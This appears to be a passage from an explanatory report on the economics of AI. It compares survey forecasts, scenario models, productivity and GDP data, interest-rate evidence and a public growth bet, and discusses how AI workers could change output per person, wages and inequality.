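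Some disagreement about AI is probably also hidden inside the scenarios. Each scenario combines office work, research and robotics, so two people can choose the same one while imagining different machines. The paper acknowledges this but argues that it matters little, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That is not very reassuring, since Chad Jones and Peter McCluskey disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about when capable robots will arrive. An economist who assumes weaker robots than the rapid scenario describes is no longer forecasting growth under that scenario.

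The scenarios specify what AI can do only up to 2030, which is a further problem for the 2045–49 forecasts. AI experts might expect much more progress over the following 20 years, and the calculation would count that as disagreement about the economy. This problem can't explain the results for 2025–29, which are nearly the same.

The paper also suggests that respondents may have relied too much on the past, since the survey displayed historical growth figures prominently. Forecasts that were inconsistent with one another had to be dropped, including 7 percent of the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 and 22 percent of the AI experts'.

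A second panel, surveyed in February and early March 2026, supports their conclusion. The median economist on that panel gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the main survey. That economist still expected growth of 2.5 percent in 2025–29, and only 3.0 percent if progress was rapid. The panels contained different people, so the higher probability doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. Both surveys ended months before METR reported faster progress at Anthropic.

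### One model, three outcomes

If the two sides disagree about AI, a single economic model should produce both low and high forecasts when only its assumptions about AI change. The model by Korinek and colleagues, which the Anthropic Institute published in September 2026, does this with three scenarios. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's economic effects, but the authors state that the views are their own.

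| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where AI does or assists the work | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of assisting one | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Result:** GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
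| **Result:** growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| **Result:** unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The scenarios also differ in how hard it is for displaced office workers to find jobs in other occupations and in how quickly employers in those occupations advertise new jobs. All the equations and the remaining inputs are the same.

The first three rows determine the gain in TFP. The authors' approximate formula, which measures savings in logarithms, gives a gain 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The share of tasks AI can affect accounts for a factor of 2.5, the saving for about 2.7 and adoption for 3. If the first two are assumptions about AI and adoption is an assumption about the economy, the assumptions about AI account for more of the difference, but adoption alone triples the gain.

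Someone could therefore accept the extreme scenario's assumptions about what AI can do and still expect much less growth. If companies used that AI for only 14 percent of the work it could affect, instead of 60 percent, TFP would rise by no more than in the substantial scenario.

Investment matters as well. In the extreme scenario, TFP rises by 13 percent but GDP by 32 percent, mainly because the capital stock ends up 56 percent larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in its rental price. They say this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would allow, but argue that AI needs mostly computing equipment, which investors around the world can pay for and companies can build in a year or two. If capital couldn't respond at all, GDP would rise only about as much as TFP, 13 percent or less.

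In Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, growth over the five years to January 2030 averages about 2.3 percent a year in the modest case, 3.7 in the substantial one and 7.9 in the extreme one. The economists Karger surveyed expected 3.3 percent over the same period if AI progress was rapid, which falls between modest and substantial. Yet the AI in Karger's rapid scenario is more capable than the AI in even the extreme scenario, because Korinek and colleagues leave out robots. The economists must be assuming slower adoption, less investment or smaller savings than Korinek and colleagues.

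Faster research contributes very little in any of the three scenarios. In the model, AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research, so when GDP is 32 percent higher, so is research spending. This raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 percent a year to 2.02 percent by 2030, but the extra third of a percentage point has little time to accumulate. Even if research spending stayed 32 percent higher forever, the stock of ideas would end up only about 10 percent larger, after several decades.

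The paper describes this estimate as a probable lower bound, because it counts AI's help in building better AI only through the assumed savings. Korinek also co-authored a model with Davidson and Halperin that includes this feedback and can produce explosive growth, so the choice of economic model can matter as much as the assumptions about AI.

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about AI itself. Of these, 52 percent expected AI to be able to run a small online business without employees by 2030, and 39 percent expected it to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by then. The researchers put the median answers about abilities, adoption and time savings into the model and got a result close to the substantial scenario, in which growth reaches 5.4 percent.

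When Karger and his co-authors asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer for 2025–29 was 2.4 percent. Some of the difference comes from timing, since the substantial scenario averages 3.7 percent over those years. The two surveys also questioned different people, several months apart. But the difference also suggests that people can expect a lot from AI without expecting much extra growth. They may not have worked out what their views on AI imply, or they may doubt that the economy would respond as the model assumes.

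### AI that assists and AI that replaces

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, tests a more basic difference in assumptions by comparing two extreme futures in a single growth model. In "Tool World", AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In "Agent World", AI can replace people in both production and research, and companies can copy it as needed, so the number of workers no longer depends on the human population. Sytsma ran the model many times for 2025 to 2045, drawing the uncertain inputs at random.

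On average, Tool World grows only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than the economy would otherwise, which is close to the sceptics' estimates. Agent World grows by 4 to 6 percent a year. The average difference between the two growth rates is 3.8 points, and the median difference is 2.6.

Sytsma reports that Agent World's GDP is about 3.6 times as large as Tool World's by 2045, although elsewhere he gives the figure as three or nearly four. A few extreme runs must be raising this average, because a steady growth advantage of 3.8 percentage points a year would make Agent World's economy only about 2.1 times as large after 20 years, and the median advantage only about 1.7 times. In some runs, Agent World's economy ends up larger by several orders of magnitude.

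Whether AI assists or replaces people is mostly a question about AI, so the difference between the two worlds seems to support Cunningham. But Sytsma points out that he built much of that difference into the model. Tool World's growth depends on human population growth by definition, while Agent World assumes that AI is safe and that companies deploy it without major transition costs or policy limits. Many of Karger's economists doubt these conditions. A government could also forbid AI from working without supervision, which would keep a country in Tool World even if it had the technology for Agent World.

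Growth in Agent World also varies widely from run to run. It depends most on how much computing power each AI worker needs and what share of its output the economy invests in computing. In about 2 percent of runs, Agent World grows more slowly than Tool World because its AI workers are inefficient and short of computing power. In runs where AI makes up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, Agent World's annual growth rate is at least 25 percentage points higher than Tool World's by 2045. So people who agree that AI will be able to replace workers can still disagree about growth across nearly the whole range from 3.5 to 30 percent a year.

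### When arguments don't change minds

Asterisk Magazine's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree about assumptions move closer together after discussing them. The institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts to estimate the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster said 5 percent and the median AI expert said 25 percent.

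The participants then read one another's arguments. They could win rewards for explaining their reasoning clearly and for predicting what the other group would say. By the end, the AI experts' median was still 25 percent, while the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5. The gap had grown from a factor of five to a factor of ten. (The article says 12, which doesn't match its own figures.)

Forecasts also failed to converge in a follow-up study, in which 22 people with opposing views on AI spent 20 to 80 hours over two months studying each other's arguments, until they could summarise them to the other side's satisfaction. This makes it less likely that participants in the first study disagreed because they had dozens of other questions to answer and hadn't spent enough time on this one.

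The article's author, a sceptic who took part in the magazine's 2023 debate about explosive growth, thinks the arguments on both sides are too weak to change anyone's mind. For example, a reader can accept Jones and Tonetti's model and keep their original opinion by choosing assumptions that fit it. In the author's view, people's forecasts depend mostly on their prior beliefs, which come from a lifetime of experience that has almost nothing to do with AI.

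Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how this could happen:

new odds = old odds × strength of the evidence

Evidence has a strength of 2 if it is twice as likely to appear when explosive growth is coming as when it isn't. If both groups see evidence of that strength, the AI expert's probability of explosive growth rises from 25 to 40 percent and the superforecaster's rises from 5 to 9.5 percent, so they remain far apart even though they agree about the evidence. Raising the superforecaster's probability to 25 percent would take evidence with a strength of more than 6.

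But starting beliefs can't fully explain the tournament results. If both groups had judged the arguments in the same way, their odds would have changed by the same factor. Instead, the AI experts' odds went from 6.3 times the superforecasters' to 13 times. The superforecasters may have found the sceptical arguments more convincing than the AI experts did, or they may have paid more attention to one another.

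The tournament also can't show whether the starting beliefs that matter are about AI or the economy, because the question about 15 percent growth depends on both. Karger's survey is more helpful because it records reasons: superforecasters gave historical growth trends as their main one, and economists often mentioned them too. Someone who starts from 150 years of US growth near 2 percent will find 30 percent very hard to believe, while someone who starts from Davidson's longer history, in which world growth has risen tenfold more than once, will find it less strange. These are different beliefs about how economies behave, and AI progress gives neither person much reason to change them.

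Actual growth would be stronger evidence. The median economist in Karger's survey saw only a one-in-ten chance that US growth would average more than 4 percent a year from 2025 to 2029.

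## What do output data, market prices and bets show so far?

US GDP grew by about 2.2 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, well below the 4 percent that would have surprised most of Karger's economists. Brown charts growth at an annual rate of 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, and Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives 2.1 percent for the first quarter of 2026. Growth was 2.2 percent in the second quarter and 4.3 percent in the third. *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”* (Chinn, 2026) reports a running estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth.

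Revisions make these quarterly figures even noisier. BEA first put third-quarter growth at 3.4 percent and raised it by 0.9 points a month later. That revision raised the estimated size of the economy by about 0.2 percent, as much as Acemoglu forecasts AI will add to TFP in three years.

By a rough calculation, an extra half a percentage point of yearly US growth would take 64 years to detect, and an extra full point 16 years. Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 percent would stand out from 2 percent growth after about three years, and growth of 30 percent after one. The calculation assumes that each year is independent and that growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, roughly what it has been since the Second World War. An average over *n* years then has a standard error of 2/√*n* points, and a change has to be about twice that to stand out.

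### Output per hour of human work

AI workers would raise output without adding to the hours people work, so they should raise labour productivity, which is output per hour worked by people. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows that productivity outside farming grew by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter, as output rose by 2.6 percent and hours by 0.2 percent. The preliminary figure, in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), was slightly lower.

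Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. This 0.8-point increase is larger than the boost Cowen expects from AI. But it only brings productivity growth back to about its average since 1947, 2.2 percent, and the period of faster growth starts almost three years before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that most of the improvement began before generative AI spread. They work at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, though their paper doesn't represent its views. They find that AI has had only small effects on total productivity so far, but think large and lasting effects are likely. They did most of the analysis in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the strong third quarter.

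Alex Imas reads the data differently, writing in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that a large upward revision had begun to show gains from AI. Both views could be partly right, since an improvement that began in 2019 could have continued after 2022 for a new reason. The national total isn't enough to separate the two causes.

Data on individual industries are more informative. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that productivity in information industries has grown unusually fast since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the economy as a whole. But an industry that makes up 5 percent of the economy has to raise its productivity growth by 10 percentage points to add half a point to productivity growth in the whole economy. In manufacturing, where capable robots should raise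 productivity, it fell by 0.1 percent over the past year.

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) sorts industries by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity seems to be growing faster in the most exposed industries, but it was before AI too, and the trends have stayed fairly consistent.

One reason for the small effect may be that few people use AI much. *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese news summary of the Federal Reserve paper, reports that over 40 percent of US workers use AI at work but only about 10 percent use it daily. The survey of executives in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found wide but shallow adoption. The measured productivity gains were smaller than the executives perceived.

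### Jobs

Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on employment as small and somewhat mixed, with some effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. One study they cite found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to other workers, according to 金融界, mainly because hiring slowed rather than because of layoffs. In a New York Fed survey, firms reported retraining affected employees more often than dismissing them.

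Job losses alone wouldn't show that the labour force is growing. If an AI worker replaces a person who then stays unemployed, the economy still has the same number of workers. Total labour grows only if the person finds other work or the AI does work nobody was doing before.

### Why a building boom is not extra labour

The clearest change in the economy so far is in investment. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimates that companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the computers and communications equipment inside them. Furman, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare this boom with a scenario in which this spending stayed on its 2015–2022 trend.

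He found that the boom has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. By the third quarter of 2026, spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its trend, but he assumes that three quarters of the extra spending went on imports. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when a company spends $100 on a data centre, including $75 on imported chips, US GDP rises directly by $25.

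The direct contribution of data centre investment to GDP depends heavily on the share that is imported. Carollo and colleagues put that share at about half, which would double the direct contribution. Furman thinks the trade data point the other way, to a share even higher than his own figure.

Some estimates are larger because they measure something else. According to Axios, Federal Reserve economists calculated that spending on AI added 0.73 points to the annual growth rate in the first quarter of 2026, after subtracting 0.45 points for imported computers and parts. Because this is an annual rate, the spending made GDP less than 0.2 percent larger over the quarter. The figure also covers software and computers in general, some of which businesses would have bought without AI.

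This spending is not evidence that AI is doing more work. Building and equipping a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not the centre is then used, and the builders are already part of the labour force. Extra labour from AI would appear later, as output that people and ordinary equipment can't account for. Furman leaves such gains out of his simulation. He thinks they have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

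The rise in share prices during the boom has also encouraged people to spend. Including this spending raises Furman's estimate of the effect on GDP to 0.6 percent. He calculates that if both the building and the gains in share prices disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the following year. Growth could therefore change by as much as Cowen's forecast without any change in what AI can do.

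Explosive growth would also require far more investment than this. If each dollar of capital produced a dollar of output a year, for example, investment would have to reach 35 percent of output. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) says the data centre boom could take 3.6 percent of GDP a year through 2032. Part of the current boom has displaced other projects. Private investment in everything except data centres and computing and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8 to 16.1 percent of GDP since 2023–24, according to Furman.

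Delivery times for some gas turbines, which data centres need for electricity, have also risen from two years to more than five. Benjamin Jones expects adjustment costs like this to limit fast growth, and this one has appeared while the whole economy is growing at about 2 percent.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have to think about the next 30 years, so market prices might contain information that output data don't. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH, or efficient market hypothesis, is the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They looked at *real interest rates*, which are interest rates minus inflation.

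People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and more reason to borrow. Companies would also want to borrow to build profitable AI workers. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, real interest rates rise. A standard formula for this is

*r* = ρ + η*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth of spending per person. As in Korinek and Suh's model, ρ measures impatience and η how much people dislike having less now than later. If ρ is 1 percent and η is 1, growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31.

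An expected catastrophe would raise interest rates too, because people who think they may soon die have little reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish therefore took the low long-term rates of early 2023 as a sign that investors expected neither an AI boom nor an AI disaster within a few decades. Anyone who disagreed could try to profit by borrowing at those rates or betting against long-term bonds.

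Their argument is strong against the view that explosive growth is certain, but much weaker against the view that it is fairly likely. Suppose growth is 2 percent for ten years, then either stays there or jumps to 30 percent for the next twenty. The table applies the same reasoning to a bond that makes a single payment after 30 years.

| Chance that growth jumps to 30% | Real interest rate on a 30-year bond |
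|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 100% | 21% |

The rate rises only slightly at first because the bond's price depends mostly on the future in which its payment is still valuable. If everyone is over 200 times as rich in 30 years, a fixed payment will be worth almost nothing to them, so a 10 percent chance of that future lowers the bond's price today by just under 10 percent. Spread over 30 years, that adds about a third of a percentage point to the annual rate.

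A half-point rise in the 30-year rate could therefore mean that investors are sure Cowen is right, or that they see about a one-in-seven chance of explosive growth. In 2025, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid roughly 2.5 percent above inflation, about a point more than in early 2023. Taken alone, that increase would fit a one-in-four chance of explosive growth.

But other things move rates at least as much, including government borrowing, inflation and central bank decisions. AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting faster growth. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) explains that data centre investment pushes rates up, although lower housing investment offsets this for now. People made richer by AI shares also spend more, which adds to the pressure. According to Furman, this demand came when the economy had little spare labour and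 inflation was above target, conditions in which the Federal Reserve normally raises rates.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to get around this problem in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by looking at long-term interest rates in the days and weeks around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. If investors had taken each release as news of faster growth, rates should have risen. On average they fell, including on inflation-protected bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that investors either expected less growth than before or considered extreme outcomes less likely. The sample is small, though, and covers models far weaker than today's.

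Stock market investors seem more optimistic. Seven companies tied to the AI boom have more than tripled in value since ChatGPT's launch, while the rest of the US market has risen by about half, according to Furman. But a company's share price depends on its own profits. Investors could expect AI companies to take over much of existing business, such as customer service or advertising, without expecting the whole economy to grow much faster.

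### A bet on 15 percent

Ben Moll has a public bet directly on economic growth. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gives the terms, relying on a description by the economist Arnold Kling. Moll loses if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises in one year to at least 15 percent above its previous peak. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Cowen about a doubled labour force, are betting that it will. The economist Robin Hanson is on Moll's side.

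Measuring from the previous peak prevents a recovery from counting as a boom. If GDP per person fell by 10 percent in a recession and then rose by 15 percent, it would be only 3.5 percent above its old peak.

Moll would pay $80,000 if he lost and receive $20,000 if he won. At those stakes, both sides break even if the chance of such a year is 20 percent. Presumably MacAskill and Patel think the chance is higher, and Moll and Hanson think it is lower. The odds don't show how much higher or lower. Moll and Imas consider even 10 percent growth extremely unlikely in that period.

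MacAskill and Patel may also need to be more confident than the break-even point implies, because they would collect their winnings in a country that had just become much richer, where an extra dollar might matter less to them. If it mattered half as much, the bet would be worth taking only if their chance of winning were above one in three.

Either result of the bet would be consistent with most forecasts in the debate. Moll would win if growth stayed at 2 percent, reached 3.5 percent or even rose to 14 percent. McCluskey's forecast of 30 percent growth by 2040 could still come true after Moll had won.

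### Separating a small effect from a slow start

The data so far are evidence against the fastest forecasts. AI investment in 2025 was a small fraction of the $25 trillion in GATE's default version. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario is still possible but becoming harder to reach. If growth was about 2 percent a year until late 2026, it would then have to average about 11 percent a year to match that scenario by January 2030.

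There is no comparable test of the slow forecasts yet. Acemoglu, Arnon and Cowen would expect growth of about 2 percent at this stage, but Erdil and Besiroglu also expect growth to be slow at first and to speed up only as AI takes over the last tasks.

Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening productivity gap between industries that AI affects a lot and those it affects little, productivity gains linked to AI investment, and lasting changes in employment among workers exposed to AI. All three would show that AI is having an effect, but even a modest effect could produce them. The indicators below would better distinguish a small lasting effect from the start of a large one.

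| Reading | Latest figure | If the effect stays small | If a large effect has begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Up 2.4% in a year | Growth stays near 2 to 3% | Growth keeps rising from year to year |
| Where productivity is rising | Fast in information, flat in manufacturing | Gains stay mostly in office work | Gains spread to factories, building and transport |
| Private investment other than AI | Down from 16.8% to 16.1% of GDP | AI spending levels off | It recovers while AI spending keeps growing |
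| Hours people work | Up 0.2% in a year | Output slows if hours fall | Output speeds up even if hours fall |

Gains in physical work would be especially informative, because Jones and McCluskey disagree mainly about when capable robots will arrive. Productivity growth that was still accelerating in the mid-2030s would be hard to reconcile with Arnon's forecast that AI's boost to growth will peak in 2032 and then fade.

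A few years of growth at 3 to 4 percent would be harder to interpret. The economist Gad Levanon forecasts growth in that range through 2031 if the United States avoids a recession, according to EconoTimes. He expects much of it to come from another spending boom, on products that better AI makes possible. If he is right, US growth could average 3.5 percent for several years while economists still disagree about how much of the work AI is doing.

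## Does output per person rise whichever estimate is right?

Output per person rises whichever estimate is right, because AI workers add to GDP but not to the population. Acemoglu's estimate implies that AI will make US GDP about 1 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise have been. Ten years of growth at 30 percent would make GDP about ten times as large as ten years at 3 percent would.

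In the imaginary country, 100 people share a GDP of $5 million, and 50 of them work. With capital fixed, the Cobb-Douglas formula implies that one more worker adds about $66,700 to GDP, two thirds of what the average worker produces. If that worker is an AI system, output per person rises by $667. People gain on average from any number of AI workers, as long as each one produces more than it costs to build and run.

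Human newcomers raise output per person only if they add more than the existing average of $50,000 each. A worker who comes alone adds $66,700, so output per person rises by $165. If the worker brings one dependant, the two together add the same $66,700, and output per person falls by about $330. For the same reason, CBO expects recent immigration to raise US GDP but slightly lower GDP per person. An AI worker would raise the average even if it added only $1,000 a year more than it cost.

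### People who stay idle

The gain shrinks if the people whose work AI takes over don't find other work. Suppose the country builds 50 AI workers, one for each human worker, and a share *d* of the 50 people end up out of work. Total labour then grows by 1 − *d* of its original size instead of doubling.

| Share of people who stay idle (*d*) | Growth in effective labour | Rise in output per person, capital fixed | Rise in output per person, capital caught up |
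|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 59% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 45% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 16% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If *d* is 1, AI workers have replaced everyone and the country produces as much as it did before. Even then, a 51st AI worker would raise output, because it would have nobody left to displace.

The extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues gives a rough idea of how large *d* might be during a fast transition. By 2030 in that scenario, AI does about 27 percent of the economy's tasks without a worker, and unemployment is 8 percentage points above normal. If 1 percent of tasks corresponds to 1 percent of workers, *d* is about 0.3. After that, *d* should fall as people find jobs in other occupations, although some might give up looking.

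Weak demand could push *d* above 1 for a while. Suppose AI replaces ten office workers, who then spend so much less that local shops lay off three more people. The economy has gained ten AI workers and lost thirteen human ones, so output falls. Korinek and colleagues leave this feedback out of their model, so their unemployment figures could be too low.

But the wages that employers save become profits or lower prices. Total spending holds up if the owners or customers spend or invest that money, and falls if they hoard it. Central banks can respond by cutting interest rates, and governments can give people money to spend. The AI workers would still be able to produce what people wanted to buy, so weak demand seems more likely to delay the gain than to cancel it, though a badly handled slump could last for years.

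### AI workers owned by foreigners

GDP counts what a country produces, whoever receives the income. Suppose foreigners own all 50 AI workers and collect a human worker's wage for each. With capital fixed and nobody idle, GDP rises by 59 percent to $7.94 million, of which $2.65 million goes abroad. Residents keep $5.29 million, about 6 percent more than before. Wages fall, but machine owners gain slightly more than workers lose.

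Residents could end up gaining nothing. If foreigners also pay for all the extra machines as capital catches up, GDP reaches $10 million, but half of it goes to foreigners because they own all the added workers and machines. GDP per person has doubled, but residents' average income is back at $50,000. If residents had saved enough to own the new machines, their income would be a third higher than at the start, even though foreigners own the AI workers.

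Gross national product, the total income of residents, is a better measure here than GDP. A country could also tax the AI workers' earnings. Many of the leading AI companies are American, so the loss of income to foreign owners looks more serious for countries that will mostly rent AI from abroad than for the United States. The problem doesn't arise for the world as a whole, because world income includes all owners' earnings.

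### Accidents and attacks

The growth models mostly ignore disasters. Korinek and colleagues, for example, list catastrophic risks among the things they leave out.

If the labour force doubled, a Cobb-Douglas economy would have to lose three quarters of its original capital for output per person to fall back to its starting level. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were 0.5, losing half would be enough. Losing only 3 percent would erase a gain of 1 percent, like the one Acemoglu's estimate implies, until people rebuilt the lost capital.

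A disaster that kills people can raise output per person, though nobody should count that as a benefit. In the Cobb-Douglas economy, an event that killed a tenth of the population and left the machines intact would raise output per person by 3.6 percent, because each survivor would have more equipment.

Some uses of AI could also raise GDP while doing harm. Cunningham notes that Acemoglu's paper discusses AI tasks with "negative social value". If AI makes fraud cheaper and households start paying for protection against it, GDP includes that spending even though they are no safer than before.

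### When better machines lower output later

In a small group of models, output can fall even if nothing goes wrong, because better machines leave young people with less money to save. The first of these models appeared in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (2012), by the economists Jeffrey Sachs of Columbia University and Laurence Kotlikoff of Boston University.

In the model, each person lives for two periods. Young people do unskilled work and save half of what they earn, which pays for machines and for their own training. In old age they spend all the income from their skills and machines and leave nothing to their children. Machines do the same work as the young, and both machines and skills last for only one period.

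Then an invention makes every machine ten times as productive. Output almost triples, but young people's wages fall by half. They save less, so the next generation has fewer machines and fewer skilled people to work with, and earns even less. When the economy settles, wages are 60 percent below their original level but output is still 25 percent above where it started, so even this model is consistent with the claim that output per person rises.

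Lifetime wellbeing, however, falls. People have 60 percent less to spend when they are young and 59 percent more when they are old. By the measure that Sachs and Kotlikoff use, this is as bad as losing a fifth of their spending in both periods. The invention benefits only the generation that was about to retire when it arrived.

Output eventually falls in two later models. In *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015), young programmers write code that helps machines produce goods. At first the code is useless after one period. Then a new technology allows 70 percent of it to last into the next, so programmers have to compete with older code. National income rises by 13 percent, then falls to 28 percent below its starting level. Wages end up 44 percent lower. Everyone still has a job, so unemployment isn't the cause.

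Part of the damage happens because people can now put their savings into the rights to old code instead of new machines. As a result, the country ends up with over 50 percent more code but 65 percent less capital.

The 28 percent fall is larger than a normal GDP statistic would show, because the model measures income in units of goods. People end up with 27 percent more services, which have become much cheaper. If they divide their spending equally between goods and services, inflation-adjusted output falls by only about 4 percent.

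*Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) gives a simpler example. Savers can buy ordinary machines, which need workers, or robots, which don't. When robots improve, savers buy more of them and fewer ordinary machines. Workers then have less equipment, so they earn less and save less. In one simulation, the output from each dollar invested in robots rises from $1.25 to $2 over a generation. By the paper's formulas, wages fall by 21 percent. Output rises by about 1 percent at first and ends up 8 percent lower than before the robots improved.

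In these models, output per person can fall even though each robot is a good investment for its buyer, because the country as a whole ends up investing less. This result depends mainly on the assumption that only the young save, out of their wages, while the old spend their whole windfall. Sachs and his co-authors accept that the effect would probably be small if the same people received the wages and the profits and planned for an unlimited future. In practice, companies reinvest profits, rich people leave inheritances, and foreigners invest where returns are high. These make a permanent fall in output less likely than in the models, but they don't make the fall in wages any less likely while machines compete directly with workers.

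A high enough saving rate also prevents the fall in output. Benzell and his colleagues find that output falls 28 percent when young people save 20 percent of their income, falls 10 percent when they save half, and rises 20 percent when they save 95 percent. No country saves close to 95 percent, so within the model, higher saving alone is not a realistic remedy.

More practically, governments can give some of the older generation's windfall to the young. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old, keeps that many permanently and pays the income from them to young people. The young can then save more, and the country ends up with nearly four times as many machines and skills as it would have without the payments. Lifetime wellbeing for later generations rises to almost three times its original level. In the robot example, a tax of about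 70 percent on income from capital, paid out to the young, leaves every generation better off than before the robots improved. Less targeted policies can make the long-run outcome worse, as Benzell and colleagues find when programmers are forced to make all their code free to use.

Much more productive robots can also solve the problem. Once robots make everything that machines can make, work that only people can do becomes scarce and its price rises. Wages and savings can then grow along with output. With the values used in the robot simulation, growth continues indefinitely if a dollar invested in robots yields more than about $7.60 over a generation, or 7 percent a year if a generation lasts 30 years. The damage therefore comes from robots that can replace workers but aren't productive enough to make the whole economy grow.

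Kotlikoff suggests in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* that economists prefer task-based models partly because those models predict good outcomes. How the models treat saving matters more than why economists prefer them. In Korinek and Suh's task-based model, high returns lead people to save more, but in the models of Kotlikoff and his co-authors, the returns go to people who spend them.

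### The average and the typical person

Output per person is an average, so it can rise while most people get poorer. If nine people earn $50,000 each and a tenth person earns $100,000, the average is $55,000. If the nine people's incomes fall to $40,000 each and the tenth person's rises to $400,000, the average rises to $76,000. The median, the income of the person in the middle, falls by a fifth.

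Korinek and Suh model an extreme case of this. When AI learns to do every task within 20 years, output grows by 18 percent a year and wages fall by about 85 percent, according to Cunningham. Everyone who wants a job still has one, but employers will pay a person no more than it would cost to have a machine do the same work, and that cost falls as machines become more plentiful. Someone who owned a share of the machines could still become very rich.

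Fast growth can raise or lower wages. Trammell and Korinek explain that if machines can replace people only imperfectly, more machines make each worker more valuable, so wages rise even though workers' share of total income falls. If machines are perfect substitutes for people, wages stop rising, and they can fall towards zero if something else, such as land, is also scarce. In a model by Robin Hanson with this last feature, growth jumps from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent once robots become cheap enough to replace workers.

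In the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 45 percent by 2030, but GDP is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI. As a result, workers as a group receive 0.5 percent more than they would have, and owners of capital receive 81 percent more.

An owner who makes no new investments gains less, because much of the 81 percent is income from new capital that somebody had to pay for. The return on existing savings, after depreciation, rises from 6.5 to 8.3 percent a year, so a household with unchanged savings would earn 28 percent more from them.

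The result for workers also differs widely by occupation. Wages in office, sales, professional and management jobs are 11.5 percent lower in this scenario than they would have been, and nearly one in five of these workers is unemployed. An accountant with few savings, for example, would probably be worse off. In all other jobs, such as building and electrical work, wages are 34 percent higher.

Korinek and colleagues point out that a country this much richer could in principle use transfers to leave everyone better off. A rough calculation suggests it could afford to. Total pay in the exposed occupations falls by 31 percent. If those occupations account for about 60 percent of all wages, as the model's figures imply, replacing the lost pay would take around 11 percent of what GDP would have been without AI, or about a third of the gain. The true cost would be lower, because some people who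 leave these occupations find work elsewhere.

Growth models don't predict whether governments would make such transfers, which depends on politics. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, worry that the owners of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power. They are responding to the economist Pascual Restrepo, who argues that workers are better off in a fully automated economy than in one with no automation. Thompson and co-authors reply that this is the wrong comparison because today's economy is already partly automated, so workers could gain from the automation that has already happened and still lose from the rest. They note that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

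### What GDP leaves out

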